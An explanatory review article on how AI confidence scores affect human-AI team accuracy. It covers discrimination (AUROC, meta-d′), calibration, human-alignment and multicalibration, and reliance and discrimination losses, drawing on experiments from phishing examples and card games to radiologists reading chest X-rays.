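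Underconfidence could lower her accuracy more. If a model with the same ranking showed 58% and 52%, she would keep her own answer every time and be right on 60% of emails, 15 percentage points below the AI alone.

Even model B's score doesn't help if the worker struggles with the same emails as the AI. Suppose she is right on 70% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, which still averages 60%. The AI is more accurate than she is in both halves, so she can't do better than follow it on every email. Discrimination is therefore necessary for a score to raise her accuracy above the AI's, but not sufficient.

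### More accurate models tend to have a higher AUROC

AUROC tends to rise with a model's accuracy, so it doesn't measure only how well the model rates its own answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains why. In this theory, each email produces some amount of evidence for "phishing" or "genuine". The model's answer depends on which side of a cut-off the evidence falls, and its confidence depends on how far the evidence is from that cut-off. When a model is more accurate, strong evidence points to the right answer more often.

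In the simplest version of the theory, a model that is right 75% of the time and bases its confidence on all its evidence has an AUROC of about 0.71. One that is right 90% of the time has an AUROC of about 0.86. Neither makes better use of its evidence than the other. (Model B exceeds 0.71 because its emails come in two levels of difficulty, while this calculation assumes one.)

Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. Ordinary d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

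*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

In the email task, the hit rate is the share of phishing emails labelled "phishing", and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails given that label. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings researchers recorded. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers and lower if they reflect only some of it.

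Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings could in principle separate right answers from wrong ones better without the models becoming more accurate.

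Across models and tasks, AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and the M-ratio sometimes gave opposite rankings. For example, DeepSeek judging positive and negative texts had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

Meta-d′ works best for questions with two possible answers. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used it for open-ended factual questions, but a later version replaced it. Without a two-way decision to measure, the calculation forced the M-ratio close to 1.

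Developers can use the M-ratio to see whether a model's confidence ratings have room to improve. But a person relying on the model benefits from any separation between right and wrong predictions, whether it comes from better ratings or greater accuracy on the task. AUROC is therefore more relevant to that person than the M-ratio, and the accuracy at each score is more informative still. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the title of their *PNAS Nexus* article, which calls metacognitive sensitivity the key to calibrating trust and making the best decisions with AI.

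### When a less accurate AI is the better assistant

Li and Steyvers used signal detection theory to calculate how much discrimination helps a team. In their model, the AI is right with probability *a*. Its scores, on a log-odds scale, follow one bell curve for correct predictions and another, centred lower, for wrong ones. The centres are *d* standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

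The simplest version assumes that the person is right with the same probability *h* on every case. She also knows how often the AI is right at each score. There is then a switch point, the score at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as she is. She follows the AI above that point and keeps her own answer below it. This gives

joint accuracy = *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)] + *h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)]

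where *r* = [logit(*h*) − logit(*a*)] / *d* − *d*/2, and logit(*x*) = ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)].

Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's correct predictions that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong predictions that do. The first term covers the correct predictions she follows. The second covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, which is right with probability *h*. The AI's calibration does not appear in the formula because she already knows how often the AI is right at each score.

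Suppose she is right on 55% of cases. With an AI that is 66% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.89, the formula gives a joint accuracy of about 76%. With an AI that is 55% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.99, it gives about 77%. The less accurate AI is a slightly better assistant because she can follow nearly all its correct predictions and reject nearly all its wrong ones. If discrimination were perfect, she would use her own answer only where the AI was wrong, and joint accuracy would be *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

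This reversal can't happen if the person is almost never right, because they should then always follow the AI, and only the AI's accuracy matters. Li and Steyvers also extended the model to people whose confidence varies from case to case, assuming that this confidence is calibrated, and found that less accurate AIs could still be better assistants.

Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers found that more accurate models usually discriminated better too. The correlation between the two was 0.84 across language models on a reading-comprehension test and 0.90 across image classifiers on the most distorted photographs. There were exceptions, including three versions of Meta's Llama that had low accuracy but a high AUROC.

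The formula also assumes that the person is equally accurate whatever the AI's score. This leaves out shared uncertainty, which can remove the gain entirely, as it did for the worker who was right on 70% of easy emails and 50% of hard ones.

### The experiment with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions with 110 online participants. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of red, blue, yellow and green dots and picked the most common colour in each. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their answer. The screen showed the correct colour after every animation.

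The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five AIs. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination, meaning how well their scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The fifth was right 55% of the time, about as often as people working alone, but its discrimination was almost perfect. The last column below shows the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice.

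| AI alone | AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

On average, the teams beat the AI alone in all five groups. With 21 to 23 people per group, chance could explain the one-point lead at an AUROC of 0.50 and perhaps the three-point lead at 0.76. The leads at 0.89 and 0.99 are much too large to be due to chance. Among the four AIs with 66% accuracy, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.99 increased the team's margin over its better member by about 10 points (*p* < .001).

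People also did better with the less accurate AI in most of the comparisons. They were significantly more likely to be right with it than with the 66% AIs that had an AUROC of 0.89 or lower. They did equally well with the 66% AI that had an AUROC of 0.99, although the formula predicts that they would do better with that AI because it was more accurate.

The participants came fairly close to the formula's predictions, so people can evidently make good use of a score that discriminates well. But the conditions were favourable. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so no trials were deliberately made hard for both the person and the AI. Participants also got feedback 100 times, so they had a chance to learn what the scores meant. And with an AUROC of 0.99, the score separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly.

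The experiment had no group that saw predictions without scores, so it didn't directly measure the effect of displaying a score. The group with an AUROC of 0.50 is the closest substitute, because its scores didn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. But seeing those scores may have affected people differently from seeing no score.

### Does better calibration by itself raise joint accuracy?

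The ideal test would change the scores' calibration without changing the AI's predictions or how well the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones, and then measure joint accuracy. Three recent studies come close, but each leaves part of the question unanswered.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports the largest effect. The researchers asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half the puzzles, with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The researchers called the label calibrated when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, but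 by only 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones.

These labels differ in discrimination as well as calibration. A high label always meant that the AI was right and a low label always meant that it was wrong on the "calibrated" puzzles, while the meanings were reversed on the "miscalibrated" ones. The result shows that people respond to confidence labels, and that this helps when high labels go with right answers. It can't show what happens when someone recalibrates a score without changing the order of its predictions.

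The two sets also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, so the puzzles may have contributed to the difference. A gain of 20 points may still leave people less accurate than the AI. In a pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles, so a gain of that size would take them to about 46%, below the AI's overall accuracy of 50%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to changing calibration alone. They asked 126 people to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Everyone had an AI that was right 70% of the time, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, each person classified 30 more, answering before and after seeing the advice:

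| Average score | Switch rate | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People switched more often when the scores were higher, but their accuracy improved most when the average score matched the AI's accuracy. With lower scores they rejected more good advice, and with higher scores they accepted more bad advice. Calibrated scores added about five more points of accuracy than either alternative, and both differences were statistically significant.

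Li and colleagues report gains rather than final accuracy. People averaged 65.1% on these photographs without help. If each group started near that level, the calibrated group would have reached about 77%, well above the AI's 70%, and the other two about 72%. These rough estimates suggest that people using calibrated scores may have been more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

The people in that group must have had some way of telling good advice from bad, because switching on a random 57% of disagreements would have gained them only about 0.57 × 4.9 = 2.8 points. They might have used the scores, their own knowledge of the cities, or both. Li and colleagues defined calibration by the average score alone and let individual scores vary by up to 15 points either side. They don't report how well those scores separated right predictions from wrong ones, or whether they did so equally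 well in all three groups. If the researchers only moved every score up or down by ten points, the result is good evidence that calibration itself matters. But if the scores also became better or worse at separating right from wrong, that could explain part of the five points.

In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter in the first experiment. But accuracy rose by only 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and 8.0 with the overconfident one, compared with 12.5 with the calibrated one. People who knew that the scores were miscalibrated also trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

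The warning and the feedback may still have been hard to act on. To correct the overconfident scores, people needed to subtract about ten points. The warning didn't give that figure, and its example, an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, had a gap twice as large. After each practice photograph, people learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they learned how accurate the AI had been. But to work out how overconfident the scores were, they would have had to compare that accuracy with the average of the scores they had seen.

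Both studies used simulated AIs with deliberately distorted confidence. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) instead recalibrated real models that predicted rain and loan repayment. Recalibration cut the ECE from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But the models' accuracy barely changed, and their Brier scores fell by only about 7% and 4%, because calibration error made up a small part of each score. The rest depended on how hard the outcomes were to predict and how well the model told the two outcomes apart.

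Recalibrating the scores hardly changed how people responded. In the rain task, 150 participants rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, given the forecast. In the loan task, 175 participants rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, before and after seeing the prediction. People's ratings followed the predictions slightly more closely with recalibrated scores than with the original ones in the rain task, and slightly less closely in the loan task. Trust did not differ significantly either.

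When Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated probabilities for how people perceive them, the ratings followed the predictions more closely. If people treat 90% as though it meant 80%, for example, the screen shows 90% when the true chance is 80%. The displayed number is deliberately miscalibrated. This may bring people's actions closer to the model's predictions, but Nizri and colleagues did not report whether people made more accurate decisions.

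## Can a person make the best use of a calibrated score?

A person who responds sensibly to a perfectly calibrated score may still be unable to make the best decisions, because the score can be right on average but misleading in the cases where the person has a particular level of confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can happen and propose a condition, human-alignment, that prevents it. In a later experiment, people with better-aligned scores corrected more of their mistakes, but the design makes it hard to say how much of this was due to alignment.

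### What a sensible person does with two confidences

In this argument, the score is the probability of one outcome, such as phishing, instead of the probability that the prediction is correct, so "genuine, 80%" counts as a 20% chance of phishing. The worker also has some confidence that the email is phishing before she sees the score.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person follows a monotone policy. If she answers "phishing" at one pair of confidences, she also answers "phishing" when either confidence is higher and neither is lower. Writing *h* for her confidence, *b* for the AI's, and π for her decision (1 for "phishing", 0 for "genuine"), the condition is

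π(*h*, *b*) ≤ π(*h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

Monotonicity is a mild requirement. Always following the AI is a monotone policy, and so is always keeping one's own answer or going with whoever is more confident. It would be odd for a doctor to treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident that treatment will help, but not when both are 80% confident.

### A calibrated score that misleads

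Suppose the filter judges emails only by their wording and links. It gives well-written emails a 20% chance of being phishing, clumsy ones 40%, and those with a dubious link 90%. The worker reads each email first and is either suspicious or not. The table shows how many emails turn out to be phishing, with invented numbers:

| | Score 20% | Score 40% | Score 90% | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
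| Worker not suspicious | 4 of 80 (5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 21 of 110 (19%) |
| Worker suspicious | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 81 of 90 (90%) | 129 of 190 (68%) |
| **All emails** | **20 of 100** | **40 of 100** | **90 of 100** | **150 of 300** |

The bottom row shows that the score is perfectly calibrated. The worker's suspicions are informative too, since 68% of the emails she suspects are phishing, compared with 19% of the rest. But among the emails she suspects, those with a score of 20% are twice as likely to be phishing as those with a score of 40%.

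This could easily happen. When she suspects a clumsily written email, it is usually because of the writing, which the filter has already taken into account. When she suspects a well-written one, she often knows something the filter doesn't, for example that the supposed sender left the company last month.

The best policy is to answer "phishing" when the score is 90%, and also when she is suspicious and the score is 20%. But this isn't monotone. If she answers "phishing" to a suspicious email scored 20%, a monotone policy requires the same answer at 40%. She would gain 12 correct decisions at 20% and lose 16 at 40%, so she does better to follow the filter every time:

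| Policy | Correct decisions out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Worker alone ("phishing" whenever she is suspicious) | 218 |
| AI alone | 230 |
| Best monotone policy | 230 |
| Best policy of any kind using the two confidences | 242 |

So the worker has information that could take the team past the AI, but no monotone policy can make use of it.

Theorem 3 in the paper states that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's score is perfectly calibrated and the outcome becomes more likely as the person's own confidence rises, yet every monotone policy is worse than the best policy. This can happen even if the score is the exact probability given the model's inputs, as it could be in the email example. More training data wouldn't help, because the problem comes from information the person has and the model lacks.

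The theorem doesn't show how common such situations are, and it covers only policies based on the two confidences. A worker who remembers why she is suspicious can override the filter when the sender has left the company and follow it when the email is just clumsily worded. If she were much more confident about the departed senders than about clumsy wording, a finer scale for her confidence would also separate the two kinds of email, and a monotone policy might then work well.

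### What human-alignment guarantees

A score is human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely as the AI's and the person's confidence in it rise:

P(phishing | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(phishing | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition. In the email example it is 0.40, because when the worker is suspicious, the chance of phishing falls from 80% to 40% as the score rises from 20% to 40%.

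By Theorem 5, if a score is perfectly aligned, some monotone policy is as good as the best policy of any kind. If alignment is imperfect, some monotone policy still comes close, falling short by at most a multiple of the alignment error. That multiple depends on the stakes, and is 2.5 if a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

That limit is very loose. In the email example, it allows a loss of 100 percentage points, but the actual loss is 12 decisions in 300, or four points. A large alignment error therefore doesn't mean a person loses much by following a monotone policy.

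Perfect human-alignment makes the best policy simple, but it doesn't mean that the team can beat the AI. The earlier five-band example is perfectly human-aligned, provided the person is equally good at recognising phishing and genuine emails. Whichever answer she gives, the chance of phishing rises steadily with the AI's score. Yet her best policy is to ignore her own judgement and follow the AI every time.

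This also explains how alignment can be good here even though Zhang and colleagues blamed "aligned error boundaries" for their disappointing result. They meant that people and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, whereas human-alignment doesn't measure whether errors coincide. The five-band example has both properties, and the person can't beat the AI there because their failures overlap. In the example with 300 emails, human-alignment fails because the person is very good at spotting phishing in one group of emails that the filter rates as low-risk.

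### Calibrating the score for each level of the person's confidence

One way to achieve human-alignment is multicalibration, which means calibrating a score within several groups of cases at once. Computer scientists introduced it to make predictions fair to different groups of people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead group cases by the person's confidence and prove that multicalibration across those groups guarantees human-alignment. Human-alignment doesn't require multicalibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a badly calibrated score can still have the right order.

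In the email example, the filter would wait for the worker to report whether she is suspicious. An email that would have scored 20% would now get 80% if she is suspicious and 5% if she isn't. The other scores would stay the same because they are already correct in both rows.

In practice, developers need past cases with the person's confidence, the AI's original score and the true outcome. One method splits these cases by the person's confidence and divides each group into equal-sized bins by score. It then replaces each original score with the share of positive outcomes in its bin. More confidence levels and bins require more data. The person must also report her confidence before she sees the score.

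The new score already includes the worker's judgement. With perfect multicalibration, a score of 80% means an 80% chance of phishing whether or not she is suspicious, so her answer and confidence give her no further reason to override it. If she always accepts the new score's verdict, she gets 242 decisions right, as many as the best policy can. The team beats the original filter, but she contributes before the score appears, much as she would if a program combined her answer with a classifier's. She could still improve on the score by using knowledge that her reported confidence doesn't capture.

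### Four tasks from an existing dataset

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for these patterns in existing records of people making decisions with AI advice. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, who estimated when paintings were made, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities in photographs or guessed incomes from census data. Everyone gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after seeing the AI's score.

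At each level of initial confidence, people's confidence in an outcome rose more, or fell less, when the AI gave that outcome a higher score. On average, they behaved much as the theory assumes. For each task, the table shows the alignment error and the ordinary classifier AUROC, which measures how well people and the AI separated the two possible outcomes.

| Task | Maximum alignment error | People before advice | AI alone | People after advice |
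|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Paintings | 0.058 | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Incomes | 0.298 | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

People beat the AI only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory, but the lead was only 0.3 points, and the other tasks don't fit the pattern well. People fell furthest behind the AI on the paintings task, which had the second-best alignment, and almost matched it on the income task, which had the worst. How far people fell short seems to depend more on how far ahead the AI started. Before people saw its advice, the AI led by 14.0 points on paintings and 7.4 on sarcasm, where people ended up well behind, but by only 5.4 on cities and 2.7 on incomes.

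The alignment errors are uncertain because each task had only about 32 different items. The researchers divided the AI's scores into eight bands, so an average band contained about four items, and one unusual painting seen by many participants could produce what looks like a violation. The AI was also unusual. As Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) explain in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, its confidence was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence, so its advice resembled a crowd's opinion.

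Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves urge caution, because they compared different tasks and could not vary alignment within one. They ran a new experiment to vary alignment within a single task.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 703 people online to play a card game. Of these, 302 only supplied data for multicalibration, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to four groups of about 100.

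Each participant played 24 rounds. In each round, the computer drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the participant guessed its colour after seeing 21 cards from the pile. Participants also rated their confidence that the card was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. They won a point if their final guess was correct and lost a point if it was wrong.

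The AI was perfectly calibrated in the first three groups because, for every probability it showed, one pile had more red cards than the AI indicated and another had fewer by the same number. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In one group, the 21 cards were a fair sample. In the other two, the computer was four times as likely to pick each card of one colour as each card of the other, which pushed the sample either towards the AI's probability or away from it.

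Suppose the AI shows a 62% chance of red for two piles, one with 45 red cards and one with 35. By the sampling rule, participants would see roughly these numbers of red cards among their 21:

| How the computer chose the cards | Pile with 45 red cards | Pile with 35 red cards | Maximum alignment error in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 15 | 11 | 0.06 |
| Pushed away from the AI's probability | 18 or 19 | 6 | 0.10 |
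| Pushed towards the AI's probability | 9 | 17 | 0.20 |

The push towards the AI's probability was so strong that people in that group saw more red cards from the pile that had fewer of them. When the AI's score was the same, they were therefore more confident of red where red was less likely, which violates human-alignment.

A guess counted as optimal if it matched the pile's majority colour, whichever card the computer had drawn. When people's first guess was not optimal, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the optimal guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. When the first guess was already optimal, those two groups kept it one or two points less often.

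The fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group, but with a multicalibrated AI. Multicalibration reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. People in this group made the optimal final guess about two percentage points more often, whether or not their first guess was optimal. The evidence for this improvement is strong when the first guess was optimal but weak when it was not, since an improvement was then only about 2.6 times as probable as a decline.

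### Was it the alignment that helped?

The 15-point difference is hard to attribute to alignment because the groups saw different cards. The researchers varied alignment by changing the quality of people's own information, which also changed which mistakes people made. Analyzing optimal and suboptimal first guesses separately adjusts for the number of mistakes each group made, but not for the kind.

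When a pile has 35 red cards and the AI shows a 46% chance of red, the AI leans towards black even though most of the cards are red. In the worst-aligned group, the cards people see are also pushed towards black, so people tend to start with the same wrong answer as the AI and its advice can't correct them. In the group whose cards are pushed away from the AI's probability, people see mostly red cards from this pile and start with the right answer. Whenever the push misleads people in that group, the AI favours the right colour. The experiment therefore changed how often people and the AI made the same mistakes along with human-alignment, and either could explain why people corrected more mistakes.

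Mistakes in the fair-sample group were different. A fair sample usually misleads people only when the pile is close to evenly split, and in those cases they are likely to be unsure and ready to change their minds.

The theory predicts that poor alignment lowers the best accuracy a monotone policy can reach. But the preprint *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports that this best accuracy barely differed between the groups, while the accuracy of people's final guesses differed more. Something else must explain most of that difference. A good policy may have been harder for people in the worst-aligned group to find, or there may have been fewer of their mistakes for the AI to correct.

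Multicalibration gives a cleaner comparison, because people in both groups saw cards chosen by the same rule. Its effect was only about two points. Full alignment might have a larger effect, since multicalibration removed less than half of the maximum alignment error. But some of the measured effect might have come from added information rather than alignment, because the new scores also drew on each person's stated confidence.

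The study doesn't establish that any group beat the AI alone. The preprint plots each group's accuracy beside the AI's but reports no test of the difference. The AI's own accuracy follows from the design. Its probabilities ran from 1/13 to 12/13 in equal steps, and it was calibrated, so accepting its favoured colour every time would be right on average in

(7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12) / (6 × 13) ≈ 73%

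of rounds. There may have been little room above that. Someone who knew the contents of every pile could do better than the AI only where the AI leaned towards the minority colour. If every pile differed from the AI's probability by five cards, as in the examples above, even that person would gain only about 0.6 points. Larger differences would leave more room.

### Finding the best policy through practice

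Even if a good monotone policy exists, a person still has to find it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied how quickly someone could learn the best policy from repeated decisions with feedback.

Without alignment, a person may have to learn a separate decision for each combination of her own confidence and the AI's score. With four levels of confidence and ten possible scores, that makes 40 combinations, and experience with one may not help her with the others. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four numbers, because the best policy has one cut-off for each level of her confidence. She answers "phishing" when the score is above the cut-off and "genuine" otherwise.

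The paper measures learning by regret, the total value lost over *T* decisions by someone who doesn't yet know the best policy. Let |*H*| be the number of levels of the person's confidence and |*B*| the number of possible scores. Without alignment, any learner's regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

√(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*)

With perfect alignment, a simple method that picks the cut-off that would have worked best so far keeps regret to at most the order of

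√(|*H*| × *T* × log *T*)

With alignment, the number of possible scores no longer matters. If we ignore the constants, which the formulas leave out, the first expression is about 1.2 times the second over 1,000 decisions with ten possible scores, and about 3.8 times with 100. Alignment should therefore help most when a score can take many values, as a percentage does.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on the records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except on the income task, methods that assumed aligned scores learned faster than one that treated every combination of AI score and personal confidence separately. These methods worked despite imperfect alignment because they required only that, at each level of the person's confidence, the outcome became more likely as the AI's score rose.

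That weaker condition fails in both the income task and the example with 300 emails. In the email example, a worker who looked for the best cut-offs would end up following the filter and miss the 12 extra correct decisions. To find them, she would have to separately track the emails that she found suspicious and the filter scored at 20%, which make up only one email in 15.

The analysis assumes that the person learns the true outcome after every decision, whatever she decides, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. These tests also used algorithms with a perfect memory for past cases in place of people. To learn the same way, a person would have to keep track of her own confidence, the AI's score and the outcome over hundreds of decisions.

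## Do people use the information that scores contain?

A team may fail to beat its AI because the person has no information that would improve on the AI's predictions. In the five-band example, the person's answers and the AI's score together never gave her a reason to override. But a team can also fail because the person doesn't use information that would help. Joint accuracy may be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Training someone to use a score better is pointless if the best possible use of it is to accept every prediction. Both failures occur, and how much each matters seems to depend heavily on the task.

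### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

To tell whether scores lack useful information or people fail to use it, researchers calculate how accurate an ideal decision-maker would be if she saw the same score and the same human judgement. She knows how often the AI and the person are right for each combination of score and judgement, and always makes the better choice. If she is no more accurate than the AI, nobody could beat the AI with that information. If she is more accurate, the difference is how much a real person could have improved on the AI's accuracy.

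Guo and colleagues use this benchmark to split a team's shortfall into two parts. Their ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's, and her accuracy is *R*. The baseline, *R*₀, is the accuracy of always following whichever of the two is better overall. People's actual joint accuracy is *B*. The last quantity, *R*ₘ, is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI on the same share of disagreements as the people did, but can pick which ones. Then

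reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. (It describes the person's choices, whereas the discrimination of a score is a property of the score.)

The worker with 100 emails can illustrate this. She and the filter disagreed on 30 emails, and with scores on display she switched on 15 of them and got 77 emails right overall. Suppose that the scores and her own confidence sort the 30 disagreements as follows:

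| Disagreements | Filter right | Worker right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 where the filter is sure and she is not | 9 | 1 |
| 10 where both are fairly sure | 8 | 2 |
| 10 where she is sure and the filter is not | 3 | 7 |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the filter on the first 20 emails in the table and the worker on the last 10. With the 60 emails that both got right, that makes 60 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 84 correct. An ideal decision-maker who could switch to the filter's answer on only 15 emails, as many as the worker did, would choose the top ten and any five from the middle row, and get 81 right. The worker therefore lost three points by switching too rarely and four by switching on the wrong emails. The most she could have gained over the filter was four points, so her reliance loss is 75% and her discrimination loss is 100%. They add up to more than 100% because she scored 77%, below the filter's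 80%.

She relied on the filter less than the ideal decision-maker, who follows it on two-thirds of disagreements. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, however, her main error was over-reliance.

### Choosing the wrong cases to follow

Guo and colleagues applied the split to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together, the people and the AI were more accurate than either alone. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI.

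In the reanalysis, the teams captured only a small part of the possible gain, mainly because people followed the AI on the wrong questions. This discrimination loss made up nearly all of the shortfall. People also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little for them. Explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss.

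The size of that discrimination loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker is allowed to know. Guo and colleagues let her see the question as well as the two answers. Because every question has its own text, the main version of their calculation in effect gives her the correct answers, which makes her the perfect chooser described earlier. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from giving her knowledge that nobody in the experiment had. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

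In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, even the generous benchmark was only marginally better than the AI alone. People must rarely have been right when the AI was wrong, so no display could have helped them beat the AI by much.

A third reanalysis covers the common practice of asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation. When predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the recommendation straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have improved how much they relied on the AI without helping them choose when to rely on it.

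As Guo and colleagues point out, a person can follow the AI on the wrong cases because she misjudges either its chance of being right or her own. Their method doesn't separate these two errors.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how experts combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgement. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible finding, they gave a probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

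In the experiment, radiologists read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities and some without, and in each case with or without the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, a model called CheXpert that was trained on 224,316 chest images, had only the X-ray.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier output. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings let researchers compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

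Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad types of abnormality, airspace opacity and those of the heart and surrounding area.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC for distinguishing patients with a finding from those without was 0.85. A simple statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

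The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI showed the probability that a finding was present, so values near 0% or 100% indicated high confidence and values in between indicated low confidence. Radiologists who saw this probability did better than those who didn't when it was below 20%, but worse when it was in the middle of the range. There were too few cases above 80% to tell whether seeing the probability helped.

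The higher error rate on the uncertain cases doesn't quite rule out ideal use of the AI, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does because extra information can't hurt someone who interprets it correctly. The typical radiologist treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm, and should therefore recommend follow-up whenever the chance of a finding is above one in three. If the AI correctly raised that chance from 10% to 40%, an ideal reader would start recommending follow-up. She would be wrong 60% of the time, compared with 40% if she didn't recommend it, but her mistakes would do less harm overall. A model of how the radiologists changed their minds gives better evidence that they didn't use the AI ideally.

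### Too little weight, and counting the same evidence twice

The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds before)

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues tested several versions of the model. The best-fitting one had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. In this version, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

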